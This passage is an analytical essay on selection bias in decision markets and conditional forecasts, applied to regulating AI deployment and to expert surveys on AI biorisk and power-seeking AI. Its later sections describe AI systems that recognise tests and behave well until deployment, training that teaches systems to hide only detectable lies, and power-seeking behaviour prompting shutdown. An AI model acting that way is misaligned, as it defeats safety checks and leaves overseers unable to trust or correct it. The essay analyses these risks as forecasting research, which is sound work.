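No bets were cancelled in Ford's markets, so cancellations cannot explain the overpricing. They would not have explained it even if Ford had tested only the features it liked, because decision selection bias doesn't show up as a gap between prices and results when only the bets that count are scored. For example, a contract on coin B that costs nearly 100 cents seems far too expensive for a coin with a 59% chance of heads, but it pays $1 almost every time the bet counts.

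The bias would show up if traders expected refunds and the company then tested every feature anyway. Employees who wrongly believed that Ford would cancel bets on unpromising features would have overpaid for doubtful ones and paid about the right amount for favourites. The data fit this pattern, but this explanation would require widespread confusion about the rules, and there are simpler ones.

One is the starting price, because a price that starts at 50 cents may stay too close to 50 if few people trade. Cowgill and Zitzewitz initially suspected this, but they found a very similar pattern when they looked only at trades after the 25th, 50th or 100th in each market. Ford used the same software for markets on its weekly car sales, and those prices were generally accurate. Their average squared error was 25% lower than that of Ford's own expert forecasts, though a difference that large could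 have arisen by chance about one time in ten.

Optimism is a more convincing explanation. Many of the traders worked in departments that create and sell new features, so they may have liked the ideas more than customers did. Google's markets suggest the same tendency. Google employees were too optimistic about finishing projects on time, which was largely under their control, but not about news from outside the company. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success.

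Some of the apparent optimism in Ford's markets could be a preference for buying over selling. Traders had to buy to bet on a feature's success and sell to bet on its failure, so the data cannot separate optimism from a preference for buying.

Inexperience probably made matters worse. The feature markets in the study lasted only 15 days before Ford began basing payouts on the final market price instead of the focus groups' answers. Employees had little time to learn from their mistakes. At Google, optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years studied, partly because experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

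The evidence of an optimism bias at Ford is tentative because it comes from 48 features and two weeks of trading. The abstract of the 2013 draft reported the bias at both Google and Ford, but the abstract of the version Cowgill and Zitzewitz published in 2015 mentions it only at Google.

Ford acted on some of its forecasts. InternetNews' *Ford taps cloud based prediction market* reported that the company had stopped early work on the vacuum cleaner after a lukewarm response in the market, and had dropped a bicycle carrier after very low trading. If prices for doubtful features tended to be too high, a low price was a good reason to drop a feature. The greater risk was that Ford would develop a feature that traded at 60 cents but that customers didn't want.

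### Testing what nobody plans to release

Ford's decision to test every feature made the overpricing measurable. If it had tested only the favourites, most of the results would have come from features that employees had priced correctly, and the forecasts would have looked much better than they were.

An AI company could do something similar by running the same safety tests on every model it trains, including those it has already decided not to release. It could then score every forecast of the test results and learn how well its forecasters judge dangerous models as well as safe ones. This would be much cheaper and safer than releasing the models. But test results only roughly predict how a model will behave once millions of people use it, just as interest in a focus group only roughly predicts sales.

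The company would also have to keep the markets open when it disliked the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had internal markets closed or restricted after traders predicted trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known failure. When Google employees bet heavily against a goal of hiring a senior executive, which the company had missed for six quarters in a row, managers instead changed their plans for the new team and the kind of candidate they wanted. They filled the post the next quarter.

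## Whether decision power or random decisions remove the bias

Hanson's advice on timing is meant to stop news from arriving between a price and the decision it informs. Two bolder proposals change how the decision is made. One lets the market decide, so that nobody can act on information the prices lack, and the other makes some decisions at random.

### Letting the market decide

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a decision market's conditional estimates differ from causal ones only when the decision draws on information that is missing from the prices. Suppose a city promises to admit a robotaxi company if, at noon on Friday, the market forecasts fewer road deaths with the company than without it. A minute before noon, traders can see both prices and know what the city will do. The city's approval will tell them nothing new about the cars, so their prices can reflect only the effect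 of admitting the company. Hanson would also pay traders more for information just before the deadline, to draw out news that might otherwise arrive during the final measurement.

The idea dates back to at least 2015, when the essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described a hypothetical market on whether someone will attack the United States with nuclear weapons if Hillary Clinton becomes president. The confounder is whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea. If the United States committed to choosing its president by the market alone, Kim could influence the choice only through prices, which every trader can see.

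### A bronze bull in Times Square

One critic of futarchy argues that a market can create a confounder even when it fully controls the decision. For example, a proposal might spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would slightly reduce national welfare. Traders may believe that the market would approve such a waste only if the economy were strong. They will then pay more for welfare conditional on approval than for welfare conditional on rejection, and the statue will be built because of that price difference.

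Let p be the chance of good times and a the chance that the market approves the statue if times are good. The critic assumes that the chance of approval in bad times is 1 − a. Then:

- chance of good times given approval = ap / [ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)]
- chance of good times given rejection = (1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + a(1 − p)]

Suppose a welfare index is 110 in good times and 100 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the statue lowers the index by 1. If a is 90%, the approval price is 108 and the rejection price is 101. The approval price is 7 points higher even though building the statue regardless of the economy would lower the average index from 105 to 104.

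The same mechanism could block a good policy. A stimulus package might prevent a recession, but if traders take its approval as a sign that a crisis is coming, the market price conditional on approval will be low and the package will be rejected.

A very weak correlation is enough to reverse a small effect. In the example, the statue wins whenever a is above 55%. A real statue at that price would cost less than one part in 50,000 of a year's American output, so a much weaker signal would be enough. Hanson's design makes this worse because he would use one standard measure of success for nearly all big decisions, as he explains in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*. A broader measure moves more for reasons unrelated to the proposal. A count of deaths caused by one company's cars would be less affected by unrelated events.

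### Where the link would come from

The formulas are correct, but they take *a* as given, and the argument works only if there is a reason for *a* to be 90%. If all traders have the same information, the prices reflect only that information, and the market is as likely to approve the statue in good times as in bad. Then *a* is 50%, the approval price is 104, the rejection price is 105, and the market rejects the statue.

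The critic replies that traders have different information and that their shared beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If traders expect bronze bulls to be approved only in good times, a trader with good news about the economy buys the approval contract, which makes approval more likely. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, an outcome that lasts only because everyone expects it. The shared belief also lets traders tie up less money. Without it, someone with news about the economy would have to bet in both markets, and the stake in one of them would sit idle until it was refunded.

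The critic overlooks that such a belief survives only while no trader is both rich enough and willing to bet against it. Suppose traders know that times are good. The approval contract trades at 109, and the rejection contract has stayed at 100 because everyone associates rejection with bad times. If the market rejected the statue, the rejection contract would pay 110. A small buyer can't profit from this, because approval would still win and the purchase would be void. But a buyer with enough money to push the rejection price past 109 would bring about the rejection, and would then collect 110 on contracts that cost between 100 and about 109.

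A reader made a similar point in the debate over *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose one treatment for a cancer is to amputate the patient's left leg, and there is a 1% chance that a scan will show this to be the best option. As long as amputation is unlikely to win before the scan, traders can safely pay a high price for its contract because they will probably get a refund. As that price nears the highest among the treatments, they risk causing an amputation that no evidence supports, so they should sell. The essay's author accepted that a trader who is sure to be the last has a reason to bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second.

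If the reader is right, a market can lead to good decisions and still badly misprice the rejected options. Such a market is little help in forecasting the harm from an AI system that regulators will probably block, because the forecaster needs an accurate price for deployment, the option likely to be rejected.

The bronze bull example therefore shows that prices can be biased even when the market controls the decision, but it does not establish the critic's claim that they normally would be. The critic admits that the real-world evidence is circumstantial. Hanson, who sees limits to what theory can show here, has said he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

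Some cryptocurrency projects already let markets decide on proposals. Traders set one price for a project's token if a proposal passes and another if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposal's sponsor to push up the first price without creating matching value for token holders, and concludes that a robust system needs human reviewers. But a reviewer who can block a proposal may act on information that the prices don't reflect, which brings back the bias.

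A safety regulator would be in the same position. It could let a market decide whether a robotaxi service launches, but it could hardly promise to ignore a fatal crash a month later. Reaching two billion miles depends on years of decisions not to stop the cars, and Hanson's argument would work only if the market controlled all of those decisions.

### Forecasters who want one option to win

Traders who bought approval contracts at 104 would be on the other side of the fight over the rejection price. They profit only if the statue goes ahead, so they have a reason to defend the statue even if they know it is a waste. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a manager who must hire one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance, while an expert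 thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%.

If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, the bets on A are void, and the expert earns nothing for correcting A's figure. If the expert pushes B's figure below 70% by pretending that B is incompetent, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The false report about B is then void, and the expert is rewarded for improving the forecast about A.

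A scoring rule pays forecasters according to their forecasts and the results. It is strictly proper if forecasters expect to earn more by reporting exactly what they believe than by reporting anything else. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can guarantee honest reports in a decision market that always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended this result by proving that strictly proper payments exist if and only if the decision rule gives every option a chance above zero, whatever the forecasts.

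To prove the "only if" part, suppose the manager will never choose option K, and two experts agree about everything except K. For any given report, both expect the same payment, because nobody will observe the result of K. No payment rule can then make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report. A flat fee would remove any reason to lie, but also any reason to be accurate.

The theorem is about what a payment rule can guarantee, but people may report honestly without a guarantee. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated a software agent that learned from its payments how to report. When the market always chose the option that looked best, the agent usually learned to report much as it did under random choices, but in some runs it learned to understate its forecasts selectively. How often human traders would learn to do this is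 unknown.

### Paying a hundredfold

Chen and colleagues also give a repair. The decision-maker chooses at random, with every option having some chance, and divides each forecaster's score by the chance of the option chosen. An option with a 50% chance pays double, and one with a 1% chance pays a hundred times as much. On average, the multiplier exactly cancels the chance:

expected score = sum over options of [chance × (1 / chance) × ordinary expected score]

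The chance that an option is chosen cancels out of the expected payment. Forecasters therefore expect to earn the same as if the decision-maker tried every option and paid for every forecast, so they gain nothing by steering the decision.

Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) turns this into tradable contracts. Buyers pay up front and get no refund. If the decision-maker takes an option that had probability φ, each winning contract on it pays 1/φ dollars.

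Suppose there is a 1% chance that the manager will hire developer A. A contract on A finishing on time costs 60 cents, and a trader thinks A has a 70% chance of doing so. The table shows the trader's profit on one contract under three systems.

| | A not hired (99%) | A hired and on time (0.7%) | A hired and late (0.3%) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional market | 0 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | 0.1 cents |
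| Chen and colleagues' scaling | 0 | +$40 | −$60 | 10 cents |
| Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts | −$0.60 | +$99.40 | −$0.60 | 10 cents |

The trader has almost no reason to correct the price in the ordinary market, but under either repair the correction is worth the full 10-cent error. The theory assumes that people care only about their average winnings. The trader in the last row loses money 99.3% of the time, so someone who dislikes risk may choose not to trade.

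Wang and Pfeiffer point out that traders don't have to know the exact chances, only trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. Traders may still lack that trust. Chen and colleagues say that a manager who promises to hire the slower developer now and then is "simply not credible", and if the true chance is zero, the contract on A will never pay.

The repair is also expensive for whoever subsidises the market. A subsidy that could lose at most $1,000 in an ordinary market could lose $100,000 on an option with a 1% chance of being chosen, and the possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. A subsidiser with a budget of $20,000 must therefore give each option at least a 5% chance. With ten options, these minimums use up half of the total probability, so the best option can have at most a 55% chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic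 Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass the risk of large payouts to a third party.

#### The effect on selection

Dividing by the chance can remove decision selection bias as well as the incentive to lie. For example, the earlier AI model has a 41% chance of being dangerous, but we now assume that the safety test is perfect and that the company releases a model 99% of the time if it passes and 1% of the time if it fails.

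An ordinary conditional market on serious harm should trade at 0.7 cents, because nearly all released models have passed the test. With Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts, a bet on harm pays $100 in the rare case that the company releases a failed model, so it is worth 0.41 × 0.01 × $100, or 41 cents, which is the interventional forecast.

This is inverse-probability weighting again, with the advantage that a decision-maker who draws lots knows the exact probabilities instead of having to estimate them. It still doesn't work if the company never releases a failed model.

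### Whether 5% is enough

Random decisions do much less if the payouts stay the same. The critic with the bronze bull considers a market that decides by price most of the time and by a coin flip in a share ε of cases. The chance of approval in good times changes from a to

(1 − ε)a + ε/2.

With ε at 5%, a link of 90% falls only to 88%. In the earlier example, the statue's lead in price shrinks from 7 points to 6.6, so the market still makes the wrong choice. To remove that lead, the coin would have to settle at least 87.5% of cases, leaving the market to decide 12.5% at most.

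This objection is right about ordinary contracts with refunds, but it doesn't apply when payouts are divided by the chance that the option is chosen. If a coin flip makes the decision 5% of the time, the leading option has a 97.5% chance of being chosen and the other has 2.5%, so their payouts are multiplied by about 1.03 and 40. The rare random cases then carry enough weight to offset the selection in all the others. The correct prices become 104 for approving the statue and 105 for rejecting it, so rejection has the higher price.

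Hanson has suggested another random method, in which officials would roll two dice and, only if both showed a one, flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Trades in some markets would count only after a double one, which happens once in 36 rolls on average. Because the coin flip does not depend on the economy or the safety of a system, prices in these markets should equal the interventional forecast. Officials could use these prices as advice the other 35 times.

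#### Buying the price

The critic's objection to this second design is that it invites manipulation. Suppose a government will award a contract to one of two firms, and the better firm is the poorer one. Bets count only in the share ε of cases that a coin decides. In the rest, officials pick the firm with the higher price with probability α. If the contract is worth B to the richer firm, and it loses L on its inflated bets whenever the coin picks it, its expected gain from manipulation is

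(1 − ε)αB − εL/2.

With ε at 1% and α at 80%, the firm wins the contract through its inflated price 79.2% of the time and loses its bets 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk about 158 times the contract's value.

In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson repeats his usual reply that manipulation makes prices more accurate if traders expect it, because a mispriced contract attracts better-informed traders. That reply is weak here because betting against the manipulator would earn less than interest. If the firm's contract trades at 60 cents and is worth 50, a trader ties up 40 cents to bet against it and gains 10 cents on average if the bet counts. The bet counts one time in 200, so the expected gain is 0.05 cents. At 4% interest, the same 40 cents would earn 1.6 cents in a year.

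One reader of the critic's essay proposed a way for opponents to bet without tying up their money. A provider would sell claims that pay out only if the coin decides in favour of that option, so a claim to 40 cents would cost about 0.2 cents. An opponent could use the claim as the stake and expect a return of 25%. Multiplying payouts by 200, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's design, would also help. The manipulator would then lose an average of 10 cents on every overpriced contract and opponents would gain the same amount by betting against it, so manipulation would cost about as much as in an ordinary prediction market.

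The critic also argues that prices from random settlement stop being causal once officials act on them, because traders will take the officials' behaviour into account. This seems mistaken. Bets are void whenever officials choose, so an honest trader has no reason to care how they choose.

Correct payouts don't help if a forecaster cares about the decision itself. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall the mayor would otherwise rent. If the hall would give the forecaster a $200 kickback, the mayor could offset it by paying the forecaster an extra $200 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park, but only if the mayor knows about the kickback. If the mayor knows only approximately how large it is, Boutilier shows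 how to limit how much the forecaster lies but can't rule out lying.

An AI company whose launch is worth billions of dollars has a far larger stake. A regulator could offset that stake only by offering the company billions not to launch, which would reward companies for building systems that look dangerous. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) likewise notes that the repair of randomising decisions is unavailable when the stake is intrinsic to the forecaster. Limiting how much the company and its investors can bet would be more practical, but it would restrict the bettors who know the most about the system.

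### Picking the best option outright

Several schemes are meant to keep forecasters honest without random choices. The simplest is to give one adviser a share of the decision-maker's profit and follow the advice. Chen, Kash and colleagues study payments for both recommendations and predictions in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A recommendation is much less informative than a prediction. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* summarises a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that such payments can draw out an honest estimate only of how well the recommended option will do. An adviser who recommends against a launch therefore has no incentive to estimate accurately how much harm the launch would cause.

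Keeping the reports secret can also work. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), forecasters report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports. Each forecaster therefore thinks every option has some chance of being chosen, even though the reports fully determine the choice. Secrecy only works if forecasters are unsure of the result, so it does not help when everyone expects the regulator to reject a system.

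*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes paying forecasters to predict something the decision-maker will learn whatever it decides. For example, a company choosing between two product lines might have a private customer survey that gives rough evidence about them. Experts forecast the survey result and earn more the closer they get. Since the company sees the survey whichever product it launches, it can score every forecast and pick the better product without randomizing.

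In the paper's simulations, the private evidence is favourable two thirds of the time for an option that would succeed and one third of the time for one that would fail. If an option has a chance q of success, the chance of favourable evidence is (1 + q)/3. A 60% forecast of favourable evidence therefore implies that q is 80%. Favourable evidence then raises the company's estimate of success to 89%, and unfavourable evidence lowers it to 67%. Software agents trained in this way did about as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's information.

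The paper also covers a company with no evidence of its own. Such a company could recruit one expert as an adviser, offer them a share of the profit, and have the other experts forecast what the adviser knows. Or it could question two experts separately and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty for agreeing regardless of the evidence. All three versions assume that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the option's true quality is fixed, and the last two also require that certain experts do not collude.

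For AI, the private evidence could be the result of a confidential safety test that the regulator runs on every system submitted for approval. The forecasts would then cover the systems the regulator rejects as well as those it approves. But forecasters would be paid for predicting the test result, so someone who expected a system to pass and then cause a disaster would have to forecast a pass to be paid.

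The regulator would also need to know how test results relate to harm after deployment. In the simulations, the decision-maker either is given this relationship or learns it from repeated choices. A regulator that blocks every system that fails the tests could not learn it.

### Random decisions about deployment

Hanson thinks that making decisions fully at random would be harmful, so on Overcoming Bias he proposes a less harmful version in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. Dropping a good proposal now and then usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. As he says, this protects the estimate for not adopting a proposal from selection, but not the estimate for adopting it.

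Random rejection corrects only the forecast conditional on rejection, so it doesn't remove the bias in forecasts of harm from deployment. Suppose a regulator reviews the 100 AI systems from the earlier example before launch and approves 60 of them, 50 safe and 10 unsafe. Randomly rejecting 3 of the 60 leaves the expected harm among the rest at 5 deaths per system, while the interventional forecast is still 11. Nobody needs a market for the forecast that random rejection does correct, because a system that never launches causes no deaths.

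Random rejection is more useful for comparing totals, such as a city's road deaths with and without robotaxis. Even then, the bets would probably have to count only when the rejection was random, a possibility one of Hanson's readers raised, because 40 of the regulator's 43 rejections in the example reflect its own judgement.

Correcting the estimate for deployment would require random approvals. If the regulator launched 5% of the 40 systems it had judged unsafe, 2 more would reach the public. With ordinary payouts, this would raise the correct forecast only from 5 deaths to about 5.5. Counting each of the 2 systems twenty times gives

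(50 × 2 + 10 × 20 + 2 × 20 × 20) / 100 = 11.

The forecast is now right, but correcting it leads to 40 deaths from systems that the regulator believed to be unsafe. The regulator would also have to let those 2 systems run until the milestone. If it stopped them after their first few deaths, as it normally would, the forecast would again describe deployment under a stopping rule.

Companies would adapt to the lottery too. If each application had a 5% chance of random approval, a company that kept resubmitting an unsafe system would have a better than even chance of getting it approved within 14 applications. The regulator would need to limit applications and decide when a modified system counts as a new one.

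Whether random rejection does little harm depends on how the proposal is worded. The person who devised the bronze bull example observes that adopting and rejecting are defined only relative to business as usual. If the proposal is to suspend a running robotaxi service, then randomly rejecting 5% of accepted suspensions means leaving some dangerous services on the road. This would supply the missing evidence about continued deployment, but it would be just as hard to defend as launching dangerous services at random.

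Lotteries are easier to justify when the regulator has no strong preference. It could draw lots to decide which of several similar cities gets a service first, or which borderline applicants may run 50 cars for six months. This could give forecasters an incentive to be honest about those choices at little extra risk. But their forecasts would apply to borderline systems on a small scale, and would help little in estimating the harm from a system the regulator would never enter in the draw.

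## Expert surveys conditional on AI capability, deployment or shutdown

A regulator that would never decide by lottery whether to deploy a dangerous system can still ask experts what the system would do. Survey organisers can pay people for taking part instead of paying out on results, so respondents lose nothing if the condition never comes true. This avoids the refunds and distorted incentives of a decision market, but respondents still have to decide what kind of world to imagine when they are given a condition. Of three surveys about AI risk, one was conditional on a high test score, one on the deployment of a system, and one on the shutdown of a system.

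### A test score as the condition

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, supposing that AI had reached certain capabilities, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

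In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of the epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The condition placed the test result in the first quarter of 2026, about two years before the period covered by the epidemic forecast.

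Selection by safety matters much less here than in the Waymo market, because a model can get a high score before anyone outside the company has used it. The forecast for 2028 would still count even if the company then cancelled the release.

A response to the score can lower the forecast without voiding it. Suppose companies and governments are equally likely to respond well to a high score or to do nothing, and the risk is 0.5% if they respond well and 2.5% if they do nothing. The correct forecast given the score is 1.5%, but a company that wants to know the risk if everyone ignored the score needs the 2.5% figure.

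Reaching the score can also raise the conditional forecast for reasons other than the tested skill. If careful developers keep virology out of their training data, the first models to reach the score would tend to come from careless developers. An early score would also suggest that AI was progressing quickly in general, including in other skills useful to an attacker.

The second effect could be large, because the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. A forecaster's overall estimate must be the average of their estimates with and without the condition, weighted by how likely each case is. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the condition can therefore give the condition at most a 20% chance.

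OpenAI's o3 model had already met that condition, matching the top virologists when the researchers tested it in April 2025. If the median expert's conditional forecast was a good guide to how experts would react, their estimates for 2028 should have risen to around 1.5%.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt that they did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after the o3 result. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. The comparison is rough because the panels were different. Some respondents may also not have heard of the o3 result, and others may have thought that safeguards had improved.

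#### A trial with novices

The later survey was mainly meant to forecast the results of a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly chose which novices could use language models in addition to the internet, and some of the models ran without their biosecurity safeguards.

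| | Completed all three main tasks, internet only | Completed all three, internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial cannot rule out that the models helped somewhat. But they clearly helped less than most forecasters had expected. Experts underestimated how well models would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much they would help a beginner in the lab. If the 1.5% forecast assumed that models that do well on the test also help beginners in the lab, it was probably too high for the models of mid-2025.

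Respondents reacted only slightly to the trial. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical trials with newer models. If 25% of the novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast of an outbreak was 0.7%. If half succeeded, it was 1.3%. Respondents thought such results unlikely any time soon, and expected a success rate of 7% with language models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

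Because Active Site assigned the models at random, a difference between its two groups would show what access to a model does for a novice. The outbreak forecasts are not causal in the same way, because a trial result is evidence of what attackers could do with the models then available, not a cause of an epidemic. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much its own release would add to the risk, which may be very little if rivals already sell equally capable models.

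#### The world that adopts safeguards

Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% with added safeguards on both AI models and DNA and RNA synthesis. Leading models would be proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Major economies would require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen customers and orders.

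The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% measures the effect of the safeguards only if nothing else differs between worlds with and without them. But countries that agree to screen DNA orders probably also spend more on detecting outbreaks and inspecting laboratories. Suppose governments are equally likely to be attentive or careless. Without safeguards the risk is 1% under attentive governments and 1.5% under careless ones, and safeguards halve it in either case. Attentive governments adopt safeguards 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. Then:

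- risk given safeguards = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 0.75% = 0.55%
- risk given no safeguards = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 1.4%

The safeguards seem to cut the risk by 61%, though they really cut it by 50%. But if governments usually act only after a narrow escape, worlds with safeguards would be the ones with active attackers, and the safeguards would look less useful than they are.

The question controlled for one important confounder by having respondents assume the same AI capability with and without safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute says it asked how their forecasts would change "depending on mitigation measures being in place". Many people would read this as adding the measures to an otherwise unchanged world. But the Institute's summary mentions no instruction to hold everything else constant, so the 0.4% could combine answers from respondents who did so and respondents who didn't.

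### Deployment in a chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks an argument about existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that can plan, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

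The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the same premises. The table gives their median forecasts from May 2023.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power if deployed, but look attractive, are much easier to build than ones that would not | 40% | 58% |
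| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the whole argument a 1% probability, five times what their separate answers imply. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

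None of the premises simply assumes deployment. The third is about what systems would do if someone deployed them. The fourth is about whether people deploy them and whether serious damage follows, so its probability combines a forecast of how the systems will behave with a forecast of how cautious people will be.

Carlsmith explains why the two are hard to separate. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed up, he argues, there would be few flights rather than constant crashes. He also expected self-driving cars to be quite safe, perhaps safer than they needed to be, by the time they were in wide use, which is the selection effect in the Waymo market. He gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects "warning shots", incidents in which weaker systems seek power and people catch them, and thinks people might respond well enough to prevent worse.

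#### Two readers of premise 4

Someone who imagines companies deploying AI whatever the warnings will give premise 4 a much higher probability than someone who imagines them deploying it only after careful checks. Suppose the first three premises are true. If people respond well to warnings, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 10%, and if they respond badly it is 90%. These figures are invented, but with a 30% chance of a good response they give 66%, almost exactly Carlsmith's number:

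0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 90% = 66%

Suppose two readers agree completely about the technology. One takes deployment to mean "regardless of warnings" and answers 90%, while the other takes it to mean "after checks that work" and answers 10%. With Carlsmith's numbers for the other premises, the first would put the chance of catastrophe at 7.1% and the second at 0.8%.

The same model gives the superforecasters' 25% if the chance of a good response is 81%, so their lower number for premise 4 does not necessarily mean they thought the systems less dangerous. They were more pessimistic about the first three premises, which together come to 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith. With premise 4 included, the totals are close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith, so most of the overall disagreement is about what happens once the damage has begun.

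Other reviewers of the argument also disagreed about how people would respond. One anonymous reviewer was optimistic about warning shots and put premise 4 at 10%, while Daniel Kokotajlo was pessimistic about society's response and put it at 90%. Another reviewer, Neel Nanda, suggested giving warning shots their own premise, which would let readers see how much of a disagreement is about people rather than AI.

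#### Selection for careless worlds

When the forecaster reaches premise 5, selection works in the opposite direction from the Waymo market. The forecaster has to assume that deployed systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which happens mostly in worlds where people ignored the warnings. In the model based on Carlsmith's number, those worlds make up 70% of all worlds before conditioning on premise 4 and 95% after. If the chance of a good response is instead 81%, their share rises from 19% to 68%.

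If people who ignored early warnings would probably ignore later ones too, premise 5 should be more likely than in a typical world. The superforecasters' low estimate of 5% suggests that some did not fully take this into account. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine all the earlier premises being true. This could also help explain why the superforecasters gave a higher probability for the whole argument than their separate answers imply. But the gap doesn't prove they made a mistake, because the medians for separate questions don't have to multiply to the median for the whole argument.

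There are also good reasons for a low number. A trillion-dollar disaster, which would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina but far less than Covid-19 cost the United States, could frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by too much. He also points to climate change, where emissions kept rising after scientists reached broad agreement decades ago, and AI could resemble either case.

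#### Checks that a system can pass by pretending

Experts who imagine careful checks before deployment would have less reason to be reassured if dangerous systems could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems would seek power after deployment, and 10 of those 20 are unable to hide it. If checks remove those 10, the share of dangerous systems falls from 20% to 11% (10 of the remaining 90). But the dangerous systems that remain are all good at deception, and may do more harm on average than the original 20 would have.

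Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will notice, even if the systems become no safer. Training can have a similar effect, because penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. A long period without incidents would then be poor evidence that the deployed systems were safe.

How a system is deployed matters even for premise 3. Carlsmith counts a system as safe in practice if it wouldn't seek power in the situations it would actually encounter. That depends partly on how closely people supervise it and what they let it control. The same system could therefore be safe in a monitored data centre and dangerous on thousands of unsupervised computers. In that case, its safety in the data centre would depend on the monitoring, just as the asthma patients' low death rate depended on intensive care.

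Carlsmith clearly tells readers to assume the earlier premises, so each probability should be read as conditional on them. He does not specify which checks come before deployment, because that is part of what he is forecasting. He also says the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. The numbers are useful for finding where people disagree, but 65% is not an estimate of the chance that a particular AI system would do a trillion dollars of damage if a company released it.

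### A shutdown as the condition

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI or existential risk, and turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. They then asked two groups how the answer to each of the most promising questions would change their forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The groups were eight superforecasters who thought extinction very unlikely and 11 experts who were much more worried.

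One question was whether, by 2050, developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems because it had sought power. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. Qualifying behaviour ranges from interfering with weapons to opening a bank account without being told to.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100, before the question | 0.25% | 17% |
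| Chance that the shutdown question resolves Yes | 38% | 54% |
| Change in extinction forecast if Yes | 2.4 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| Extinction forecast if Yes | about 0.6% | about 24% |
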